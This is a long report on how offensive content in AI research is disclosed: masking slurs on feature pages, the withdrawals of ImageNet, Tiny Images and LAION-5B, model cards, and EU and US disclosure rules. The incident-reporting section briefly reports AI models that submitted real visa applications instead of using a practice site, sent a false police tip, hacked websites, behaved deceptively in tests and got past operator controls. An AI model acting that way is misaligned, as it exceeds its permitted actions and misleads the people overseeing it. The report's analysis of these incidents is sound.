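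In *What Did You Call Me?*, Anderson and Lepore (2013) proposed that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that anyone who produces one breaks the prohibition, whatever the purpose. The usual explanation is that slurs offend because they communicate contempt for a group, but quotation should then remove the offence, as it does with "liar", and quoted slurs still offend. On Anderson and Lepore's view, a content note that disowns the quoted text does not remove the offence, because the word is still prohibited. *Unmasking Slurs*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, connects the theory to the common belief that a slur is "phonetically toxic" even in news reports and scholarly discussion.

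Critics object that people usually ban a word because something is already wrong with it, and that a ban alone doesn't explain how a slur differs from an ordinary swear word. *Slurs under quotation* replies that the contempt in a quoted slur can still affect a reader psychologically, even though the writer is not expressing it. The paper also distinguishes offending someone from derogating a group, and a quoted slur may offend but normally does not derogate. A theory based only on prohibition also has trouble explaining how slurs create and reinforce hostile attitudes.

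The reply is more persuasive, and more useful to a laboratory. A person who objects to a feature page might mean that it insults their group or that it was painful to read. Careful quotation is a good answer to the first complaint, but it doesn't make the page less painful to read.

A newer version of the dispute bears on whether asterisks help. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) note that merely producing a slur is often taboo, and they attribute a slur's effects to its articulations, the forms in which people say or write it. Antony (2025) replies in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* that these forms offend because people recognise them as a particular word. If Antony is right, replacing one vowel with an asterisk should do little for a reader who still recognises the word at a glance. It could help more if the form itself causes the harm.

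Park and colleagues' interviews fit both possibilities. One participant said that softened phrases hardly offended her, while another felt that a comment still demeaned its target even without the aggressive wording. But the software paraphrased whole expressions, so the experiment did not test the effect of asterisks.

### Repeating a stereotype in order to report it

A label that mentions Muslims and terrorism contains no slur, so there is no word to mask. The concern is that readers will remember the link between the two and forget that the laboratory was describing a fault in a model.

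The closest evidence Kirk and colleagues cite is a 2018 study by Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand, which found that people were more likely to think a false news headline was accurate if they had already seen it. Kirk and colleagues say this can happen even when readers know the claim is false. The result is a reason for caution, but a headline reports a specific event that most readers can't check, whereas people have usually come across a common stereotype many times before. Seeing it once more on a feature page might have very little effect, unless the stereotype is new to the reader.

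Some of the people who read unaltered comments in the HateBuffer experiment had a related worry. One began to wonder whether certain baseball players had really done something wrong, despite having seen no reason to think so. People who read altered comments said the changes gave them some distance from the opinions. Participants reported these impressions in interviews, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

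Kirk and colleagues recommend printing a correction beside a false claim, and a label can include a short one. "Racist claims about crime", one of Anthropic's labels for Claude, identifies the claims as racist, but "References to Muslims and Islam being associated with terrorism and extremism" doesn't identify the association as a stereotype. "Stereotype linking Muslims with terrorism" would be shorter and clearer, if someone had checked that the examples contained the stereotype and were not mostly news reports about particular attacks.

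### Four ways to show a feature's examples

A laboratory could show a feature's top examples in full, mask the offensive words, hide the passages behind a button, or publish only the label.

| Display | Likely effect on readers | What a researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Readers see abuse at once, perhaps by accident | Nothing |
| Masked words | Text seems milder, with no proven benefit to mood | The exact words that activate the feature |
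| Label, then click to reveal | Fewer people look, though many still will | A little time |
| Label alone | Nobody reads the abuse | Any means of checking the label |

Masking can mislead researchers by making a feature's label seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a feature is labeled as detecting a slur and is active on one word in each of 20 passages. In 14 passages the word is the slur, and in six it is a harmless word that contains the same letters, much as the "coffee" feature in Llama also responded to "coffin". If software replaces every active word with the placeholder SLUR, all 20 passages appear to confirm the label, although only 14 do.

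A mask that keeps most of the letters would avoid this mistake, but readers could easily work out the slur. Paraphrasing is worse, because the feature's activity depends on the exact text and the page would show words the model never processed. A laboratory that masks examples in a paper can keep the evidence by linking to the originals and stating how many different words the mask covers.

Publishing the label alone exposes readers to the least offensive material, but they have to trust a description that may be wrong. For example, the labels for the race features in Gemma 2 left out associations with cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds, which were visible only in the passages.

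Hiding the passages behind a button keeps all the evidence. In the HateBuffer experiment, the groups that read paraphrases took seven to eight minutes longer than the control group. Clicking was probably not the cause, because the group with buttons was no slower than the group without them. One button for a whole page would take a researcher almost no time. A feature's label should be visible before the click, including when a visitor arrives through a random-feature button. An unlabelled feature needs at least a note that nobody has checked its examples. A laboratory should still expect many visitors to click, including some whom the text will upset.

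None of these trials tested people reading interpretability research, who may be more used to offensive text or may see far more of it. A test could give researchers a set of feature pages, some with deliberately wrong labels, and randomly assign each person to one of the four displays. Comparing how many wrong labels each group caught would show how the displays affect accuracy, and comparing changes in mood would show whether any of them reduce distress.

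## What happened when datasets were found to contain slurs and stereotypes

Researchers were finding slurs and stereotypes in training datasets before feature browsers existed, so the record of what follows disclosure is longer for datasets. The maintainers of ImageNet deleted most of its categories for people, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images took the whole dataset offline. LAION, a German non-profit, admitted that its dataset LAION-5B contained racist material, but withdrew it only after a researcher found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse.

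### Questions for a dataset's creators

Before any of these cases became public, researchers had proposed standard questions for creators to answer. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document giving its test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions, and three bear directly on offensive or sensitive content:

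- Does the dataset contain anything that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and why?
- Does it identify groups of people, for example by age or gender? If so, how, and how large is each group?
- Does it contain sensitive data, such as people's racial origin, sexual orientation, religion, health or criminal record?

Creators who read the questions before collecting data can still change their plans, and users can judge whether the dataset suits their purpose. Gebru and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, where a lack of diversity in clinical trials led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for some ages, sexes and races. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the answers, because they wanted the work of answering to make creators think. By that standard, a catalogue of machine-written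 feature labels informs readers but doesn't make anyone at the laboratory consider what the features mean.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a similar document for collections of text. It records why the creators chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts contain and who the speakers were. This information is better for identifying whose language is missing than for finding abuse. Bender and Friedman wanted to require it partly to "protect companies from public embarrassment", a concern that might also tempt a company to disclose nothing.

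Datasheets are well known. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for the datasheets paper, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet. Neither paper measures how thoroughly dataset creators answer the questions. The work involved is one likely obstacle. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a shorter format for the rest because the full one took too many resources.

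### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet, which researchers built in 2009, has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words developed at Princeton University. The team searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to pick the ones that matched. The team dropped categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or slurs, but missed others. The finished dataset had 2,832 categories for people.

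In September 2019 Kate Crawford, a co-author of the datasheets paper, and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these categories to public attention. They trained a model on only the categories for people and put it on a website called ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the site drew a box around each face and added the model's label. The accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, printed many of the dataset's labels in full. In ImageNet, a picture of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Crawford and Paglen objected to the whole practice of labelling strangers as debtors or snobs, which assumes that a person's character shows in a photograph.

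Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so a classifier trained on that subset could not have labeled anyone a "loser". ImageNet Roulette showed how a model would behave if it learned the other labels, but not how ImageNet models usually behaved. Steering a model with an extreme feature value has the same limitation.

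ImageNet's maintainers had already begun a review, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how they examined every category for people. In a post on ImageNet's website, Yang and colleagues say the project began in September 2018 and that they disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. ImageNet Roulette therefore did not cause the review, but it may have influenced when the public heard about it, since the post appeared on 17 September 2019.

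Twelve graduate students sorted the categories into those that were offensive in any context, those that were sensitive (offensive in some contexts) and those that were safe. Online workers then rated how easily each sensitive or safe word brought an image to mind, because nobody can recognise a philanthropist, for example, from a photograph. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Group | Categories | Example |
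|---|---|---|
| Offensive in any context | 438 | Racial slurs |
| Sensitive | 1,155 | Labels for religion or sexual orientation |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | Philanthropist |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | Programmer |

The first two groups, 1,593 categories, covered 600,040 images, or just over half of the images in the categories for people. Fewer than a third of these categories were offensive in themselves. Yang and colleagues published the WordNet catalogue number of each category instead of the words, so readers could look up the numbers and check each decision without reading a page of slurs.

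Deleting offensive words could not remove every stereotype. Images in the "Bahamian" category mostly showed people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The label is inoffensive, so someone has to look at the pictures to notice the stereotype.

The researchers also recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images. They thought it would be unethical to release these records, so they planned a web tool that would use them to return balanced sets of images. To keep users from working out the labels, the tool would leave out 10% of the smaller group. This safeguard is weak when one group is much larger. If a category has 80 images labelled as men and 20 labelled as women, the tool would return 18 of each and leave out 64, of which 62 are labelled as men. A user who guessed "man" for every missing image would be right 97% of the time.

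In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 of the full dataset's categories for people, leaving 130. The popular subset kept all 1,000 of its categories, so the removal didn't affect people who trained object-recognition models on it, but researchers studying how ImageNet had classified people lost the official copy of the removed categories. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removal as a first step but questioned whether "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem. They took ImageNet Roulette offline in September 2019, saying it had made its point.

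### 80 Million Tiny Images

A dataset from MIT and New York University, 80 Million Tiny Images, also took its labels from WordNet, but nobody had reviewed them. It contained 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) showed in *Large image datasets* that its labels included racial slurs and sexual insults for women. VentureBeat reported that one racial slur was the label for nearly 2,000 images.

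Prabhu and Birhane published image counts and sample pictures for some of the offensive labels. They masked the slurs with asterisks and noted that the dataset's website still showed the worst one in full. They disclosed less about ImageNet, where they had easily used reverse image search to match people in voyeuristic photographs, most of them women, to their real identities. They alerted the curators but did not publish how many of these images there were or where to find them, because they feared drawing attention to them.

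It made sense to publish the slur labels but not a list of the photographs, because the labels exposed a fault in the dataset and the list would have exposed particular women. Similarly, disclosing a slur feature reveals a fault in the model, while releasing a probe for sexual orientation could expose particular people.

Prabhu and Birhane asked the owners to delete the offensive categories, and argued that large datasets should stay open so that outsiders can audit them. After the technology news site The Register contacted MIT, the owners apologised, took the whole dataset offline permanently and asked everyone to delete their copies. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprinted their explanation that the images were too numerous and too small for people to inspect reliably.

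That explanation is only partly convincing. The labels were ordinary words, so a short program could have deleted every image filed under a slur. But offensive pictures with harmless labels would have remained, and finding those among 79 million thumbnails would have been very difficult.

Because of the withdrawal, outsiders can no longer download the images from the owners and repeat the audit. Some of the record survives because Prabhu and Birhane had published a file listing 75,846 nouns from the dataset and the number of images for each. Two smaller collections drawn from the dataset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also stayed in use.

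### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was more than 70 times as large as Tiny Images. Released in March 2022, it consisted of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The datasheet in the paper introducing it, *LAION-5B*, states that the dataset contains racist and abusive material. LAION kept this material for safety researchers and people who wanted to build cleaner datasets. The datasheet warns against ever putting a model trained on the unfiltered data into production.

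Other answers are much less informative. LAION confirmed that there was some sensitive data, a category that includes religion and health, but did not say which kinds or how much. It answered three consecutive questions with only "No", the sort of reply Gebru and colleagues had tried to discourage.

The datasheet also shows that LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to help choose what went into the dataset. LAION kept an image with an English caption only if a version of CLIP gave the pair a cosine similarity above 0.28. OpenAI's researchers had found neurons in another version of CLIP that linked Islam with terrorism, so associations of this kind may have influenced which pairs LAION kept.

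Developers largely ignored the warning about production. LAION had released the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use, and one of its two sponsors was Stability AI, which sells image generators. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, and Google confirmed that it had used LAION data for the first version of its generator, Imagen. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites the many models trained on LAION-5B as evidence that people can use a public dataset regardless of its curators' intentions.

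In November 2023, *Into the LAION's Den* compared hateful captions in samples from LAION-400M and the newer LAION-2B, which is the English part of LAION-5B. Hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B, the larger dataset. The audit also found that filtering by a score based only on the image let harmful captions through.

LAION withdrew its datasets the following month because Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images so that researchers did not have to view them. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of them confirmed. The 1,008 confirmed links were about one in 5.8 million.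 LAION had not withdrawn any datasets over the racist material it acknowledged in its datasheet.

LAION complained that it first heard of the finding from Bloomberg, a day before the report came out. It argued that the Stanford Internet Observatory should have warned it earlier so that it could act before publication. The Observatory had reported the links to child-protection organisations, which could try to get the images themselves removed. But the complaint seems fair, because LAION could delete the links from its own files at once.

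In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It matched its records against lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008 (LAION, 2024). Many of the other links were probably dead. LAION also removed about 65 million links that its filters flagged as suspicious, and about 176 million in a stricter version. Researchers have to give their affiliation and accept that the data may contain disturbing material.

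Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the links that were removed. The comparison does not reveal which links led to abuse, because only about one in 29,000 of the removed links did.

The cleaning probably left many hateful captions in place. Even the stricter version relies mainly on a score for unsafe images, the kind of filter that missed harmful captions in the 2023 audit.

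### The dispute over withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset stops its owners from distributing it and from showing strangers' photographs beside insults, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded or models trained on them. Crawford and Paglen argued that withdrawal also destroys evidence, because researchers can no longer trace a working system's bias back to its training data.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in the entire dataset, which was available to researchers, and studied how its biases carry over into models. Outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI's original CLIP models because the 400 million training pairs are private. They can look up the neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, but they cannot find the training images that produced it.

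There is good evidence that people keep using withdrawn datasets. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls them "zombie datasets" and describes research by Sasha Luccioni, Frances Corry and colleagues on six popular datasets that stayed in use after being withdrawn for problems such as offensive images and privacy violations. Withdrawn data can also persist inside newer datasets. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives the example of developers who added masks to faces from withdrawn collections to improve face recognition during the pandemic. It notes that derived versions can lose the original's warnings, and that researchers have published hundreds of papers based on such data.

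Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, in 2019. One study found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it after the withdrawal. A later study, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found four in December 2022. Use may have fallen, but the lower count may also be due to different search methods, and neither count includes private projects.

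People may keep using withdrawn datasets partly because the withdrawals are poorly explained. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over, which gave nobody a reason to delete a copy. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and owners often leave no explanation or instruction to stop using it. The paper recommends posting a clear notice where people used to find the data, as the website Papers with Code did for Tiny Images.

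Even a clear notice can get separated from the material it describes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a training collection of scientific text, and estimated that it contained about a third of them. For 115 of the 145 papers it checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. This example concerns papers rather than datasets, but a model trained on the collection would likewise get the material without the warning.

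Models are also hard to recall once people have downloaded them. The Stanford report recommended that distributors stop offering models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the removal did not affect copies on people's computers.

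For offensive but legal material, a restricted archive is probably better than deletion. The owner could stop public downloads, explain why, publish the labels and image counts, and let auditors apply to see the rest. People in the photographs who never agreed to their use could still reasonably object, so the archive would need a way to remove their images. Illegal images must be deleted, and LAION's method lets an owner do this without destroying the rest of the dataset.

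### How far the comparison with features goes

Anyone with a copy of Tiny Images could search the labels for a slur, count the images under it and get the same number as Prabhu and Birhane. A feature inside a model is harder to verify because researchers infer it using a tool, such as an autoencoder. A second autoencoder trained on the same model may not contain the feature, and the feature's label may be wrong. A laboratory that reports a slur feature therefore needs to publish more evidence than a dataset's owner who reports a slur in the labels.

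The comparison with features inside models is closer for stereotypes. No search would have found the problem with the Bahamian costumes, and the twelve students who reviewed ImageNet had to judge which labels were sensitive. Other reviewers might have chosen different labels, just as reviewers might disagree about whether a feature about Islam and terrorism represents a prejudice or a news topic.

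Removing an ImageNet category keeps future models from learning that label from ImageNet, but removing a feature from an autoencoder leaves the underlying model unchanged. Ablating the feature inside the model would change the model's behaviour, but might make it worse at recognising hate speech. Deletion is not always right for datasets either, because software that detects abuse has to learn from examples of it. In the experiments with 4chan posts, models trained on more of the posts were better at detecting toxic language.

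Downloaded feature files are as hard to recall as copies of a dataset. A laboratory should therefore attach any warning to the files themselves rather than rely on a web page, which may disappear.

Datasheets would also work well for sets of features, with a few new questions. These could cover which texts the labels came from, whether a person had checked the labels that name social groups, and what happened when researchers ablated those features. The datasheet should also state how many features the laboratory removed for each reason. Goodfire's figure of 30% would not be enough, because it combined harmful features with dead ones.

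## Model cards, system cards and legal disclosure duties

Datasheets cover training data, so a model card is the more obvious place for a developer to report a stereotyped concept inside the model. Few developers do this, and neither the European Union nor the US government clearly requires them to.

### Results for each group

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- to two-page document. Its nine sections would include the model's intended uses, the data used to test it and any ethical concerns. The paper's most important idea for detecting bias was to report test results separately for each relevant social group and for combinations of groups.

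They explain the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Averages can hide the same pattern in a model's errors. Suppose a moderation tool wrongly flags these shares of harmless comments, with equal numbers of comments from each of the four groups:

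| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| White | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model card that reported results separately by race and by gender, but not for the two combined, would make the tool look perfectly fair, even though it flags Black women nine times as often as Black men.

One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards covers a toxicity detector built by Jigsaw, a Google company. To test it, researchers inserted words for different groups into the same set of toxic and harmless template sentences, then measured how well the detector told the two kinds apart for each word. The first version did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth did much better after the team worked on the problem. Users had already noticed the fault in the first version, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a team preparing a card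 before launch might have found it sooner.

This card reports a serious bias without quoting any abusive language. But a card can only compare groups that are labelled in the test data. The other sample card, for a detector of smiling faces, gives results by age and gender but not by race or skin type, because the photographs had no such labels. Looking inside a model could suggest which groups to add to the tests.

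Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability only as an optional extra. One of the methods they list, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a direction for a concept the researcher has chosen, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. A developer could therefore have reported something close to a feature on a model card in 2018, but the template had no section for it.

### Who checks a card

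Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also wanted outside audits.

Claims about a model's internal features are harder to check than claims about its outputs. Anyone with access to Jigsaw's detector could repeat the template-sentence test. If a company writes that it looked for stereotype features in a closed model and found none, outsiders cannot repeat the search or tell how thorough it was. The interpretability results in Anthropic's recent system cards mostly concern deception, but a reader could easily mistake a long chapter of them for a general examination of the model's internals.

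A card can still be useful when it makes specific claims that critics can try to disprove, rather than saying only that the developer takes bias seriously. It is most likely to reassure people without informing them when it describes tests in general terms and omits the prompts, the numbers or the groups covered.

### What surveys of practice have found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), the first large survey of model cards, covered Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In October 2022, the site had 74,970 model repositories. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers often left sections of the cards empty. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so these figures are now out of date.

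A smaller survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 cards on the same site and sorted their contents into 11 categories, one of which was interpretability. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing needs. About 60% listed unsuitable uses, and fewer than 20% gave details on interpretability. The share that described internal concepts is probably lower still, because "interpretability" can also mean a chart of which words influenced an answer.

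*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, rather than individual cards, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American companies in this group want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

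The researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time, so the fall from 58 does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they had published. Some companies did, however, stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Companies usually published tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

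None of the 100 indicators covers internal features. The closest ones measure whether the developer lists the risks it considered, tests for them before release and lets outsiders reproduce the tests. A developer could presumably satisfy all three by testing only its model's answers.

Adding such an indicator might prompt some new disclosure. In 2024 the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The request was less effective for the 2025 edition, when the researchers had to gather information themselves on six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba. An indicator on features would need careful wording, because a company that never searched for stereotypes could truthfully report that it had found none.

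### European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Among other duties, Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and explanation requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

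The technical documentation must include the developer's evaluation results and any methods it used to detect biases in its data. The Act does not mention features. If a laboratory used an autoencoder to look for stereotypes as part of its formal evaluation, the results probably belong in the documentation. If one of its researchers came across a stereotype while studying something else, the laboratory could more easily argue that the finding does not belong there. The public would not see the finding in either case.

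Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lending system that turned down applicants because they were Muslim might qualify, but a feature that links Muslims with terrorism would not unless it led to a similar outcome.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lets developers show voluntarily that they comply. Signatories of its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and publish a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They must always assess the risks of biological and similar weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, so a stereotype could appear in the report,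 but only if the developer judged it serious and widespread enough. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, rather than what the companies had found in them.

#### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer may need to know people's religion to test whether a model treats religious groups differently. European data protection law prohibits most processing of such information. Article 10 of the AI Act adds a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymous data would not be good enough. Providers must record why they needed the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected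 the bias.

This permission covers the data used for a test and does not require anyone to publish the result. It could make the result harder to verify, because an outside team could not get the same records to repeat the test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A laboratory that wants to study a general-purpose model this way would need to check which version is in force.

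### United States

The closest American equivalent is a federal rule on government purchases. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies must require the language models they buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, lists the memorandum as expiring in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

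The required disclosures mainly concern political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the OMB memo directs vendors to measure and disclose such bias in their models. The executive order lets vendors show neutrality with documents such as evaluations and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and tells officials to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor would therefore probably not have to report a feature that links Muslims with terrorism unless the feature made the model's answers inaccurate or partisan. Any report would go to the agency buying the model, not to the public.

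The rule could also discourage some disclosures. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour, so a vendor that had suppressed a race feature to make its model fairer might worry about how an official would interpret the change.

Hickok (2026), in the online publication Lawfare, criticised the memo for weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate their own models. Model cards have the same weakness, since developers report on their own models.

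#### Incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website instead of a practice copy. The White House's AI task force responded by ordering all AI companies to report incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties.

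Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that it covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and gets past its operator's controls, as well as near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. A stereotype inside a model is neither an action nor an event, so it falls outside both definitions. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks and would not normally cover it either.

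| Rule | Would a developer have to report an internal stereotype? | To whom? | Publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Probably, if formal evaluation found it | AI Office or national authorities, on request | No |
| EU rules for systemic risk | Only if it posed a systemic risk or led to a serious incident | AI Office | At most in a summary |
| EU permission to use sensitive data | No | Nobody | No |
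| US purchasing memo | Probably only if it affected the accuracy or neutrality of answers | The agency buying the model | No |
| US incident reporting | No | Nobody | No |

### Why a company might not write it down

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time. This helps others prevent the next failure, but it could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. An engineer's memo about a race feature can likewise help others prevent failures and serve as evidence against the company.

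Recent inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, show how such a memo could reach a regulator. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

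The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Press reports do not mention stereotypes, but a request for documents about safeguards could cover a memo about a biased feature.

#### Would a feature prove discrimination?

US discrimination law generally recognises two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff argues that someone treated them worse because of a characteristic such as race. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff argues that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs could still sue under laws that allow such claims.

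A race feature alone would be weak evidence for either claim. Google's Gemma 3 carried information related to applicants' names through most of its layers, yet it approved Black and white mortgage applicants at almost the same rate. The different approval rates that appeared when researchers changed the bank's instructions would be much stronger evidence for a plaintiff. The feature might then help explain the gap. It could also help the defence if ablating it left the decisions unchanged.

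An internal memo about an offensive feature might damage a company more in court than the feature itself. If an engineer warned in a memo that a model associated Black patients with violence, and the company sold the model to hospitals without further tests, a plaintiff could argue that the company knew about the risk and ignored it. A cautious company might respond by not looking for such features, by discussing them only aloud, or by sending every finding through its lawyers to claim legal privilege. All three would make it harder for engineers to learn of the problem and fix it.

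Under US lending law, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from being used against it if it corrects any likely violation it finds. It loses this protection if it voluntarily publishes the results. The rule therefore encourages lenders to look for bias and fix it, but discourages them from publishing what they find. Because the rule protects only lenders, a laboratory whose model a bank uses could not rely on it.

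### Why concealment can cost more

The opposing argument is that a laboratory faces greater legal risk if it hides a finding that later comes out. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by leaving out important information. A laboratory that advertised its model as unbiased while holding contrary test results would be in a worse position than one that had published those results and made no such claim. A group of state attorneys general made a related accusation on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, when they sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

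Government contracts add legal risk for vendors. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* describes compliance with the two principles as material to payment and says agencies can end a contract over a violation. Fiddler sells AI monitoring tools, so it has an interest in making the rules sound strict. But under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's losses. An unpublished finding that contradicted the vendor's evaluation could be strong evidence that the vendor knew its statement was false.

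Late disclosure can also look like concealment. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's inquiry became public amid scrutiny of incidents the companies had not previously disclosed.

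Disclosure doesn't guarantee better treatment. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications, and it received a subpoena within a week. The disclosure did not cause the FTC's investigation, which had already begun in the summer.

The argument against concealment is therefore strongest when a company has made public claims about fairness or sold its model to the government. A company that has done neither may still think it is better off staying silent, although outsiders can often find a bias without access to the feature.

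### An example of a disclosure

The illustrative entry below shows how a developer could report the race feature that Ahsan and Wallace found in Gemma 2. The findings are real, but neither Google nor the researchers published this entry.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, the version trained to follow instructions |
| Tool | Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 features, layer 12. Google trained it on the base model, not on this version. |
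| Data | Hospital discharge summaries for adult patients who identified as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. |
| Label | "African-American" (written by a language model). A person who read the top examples also found cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and trouble with the police. |
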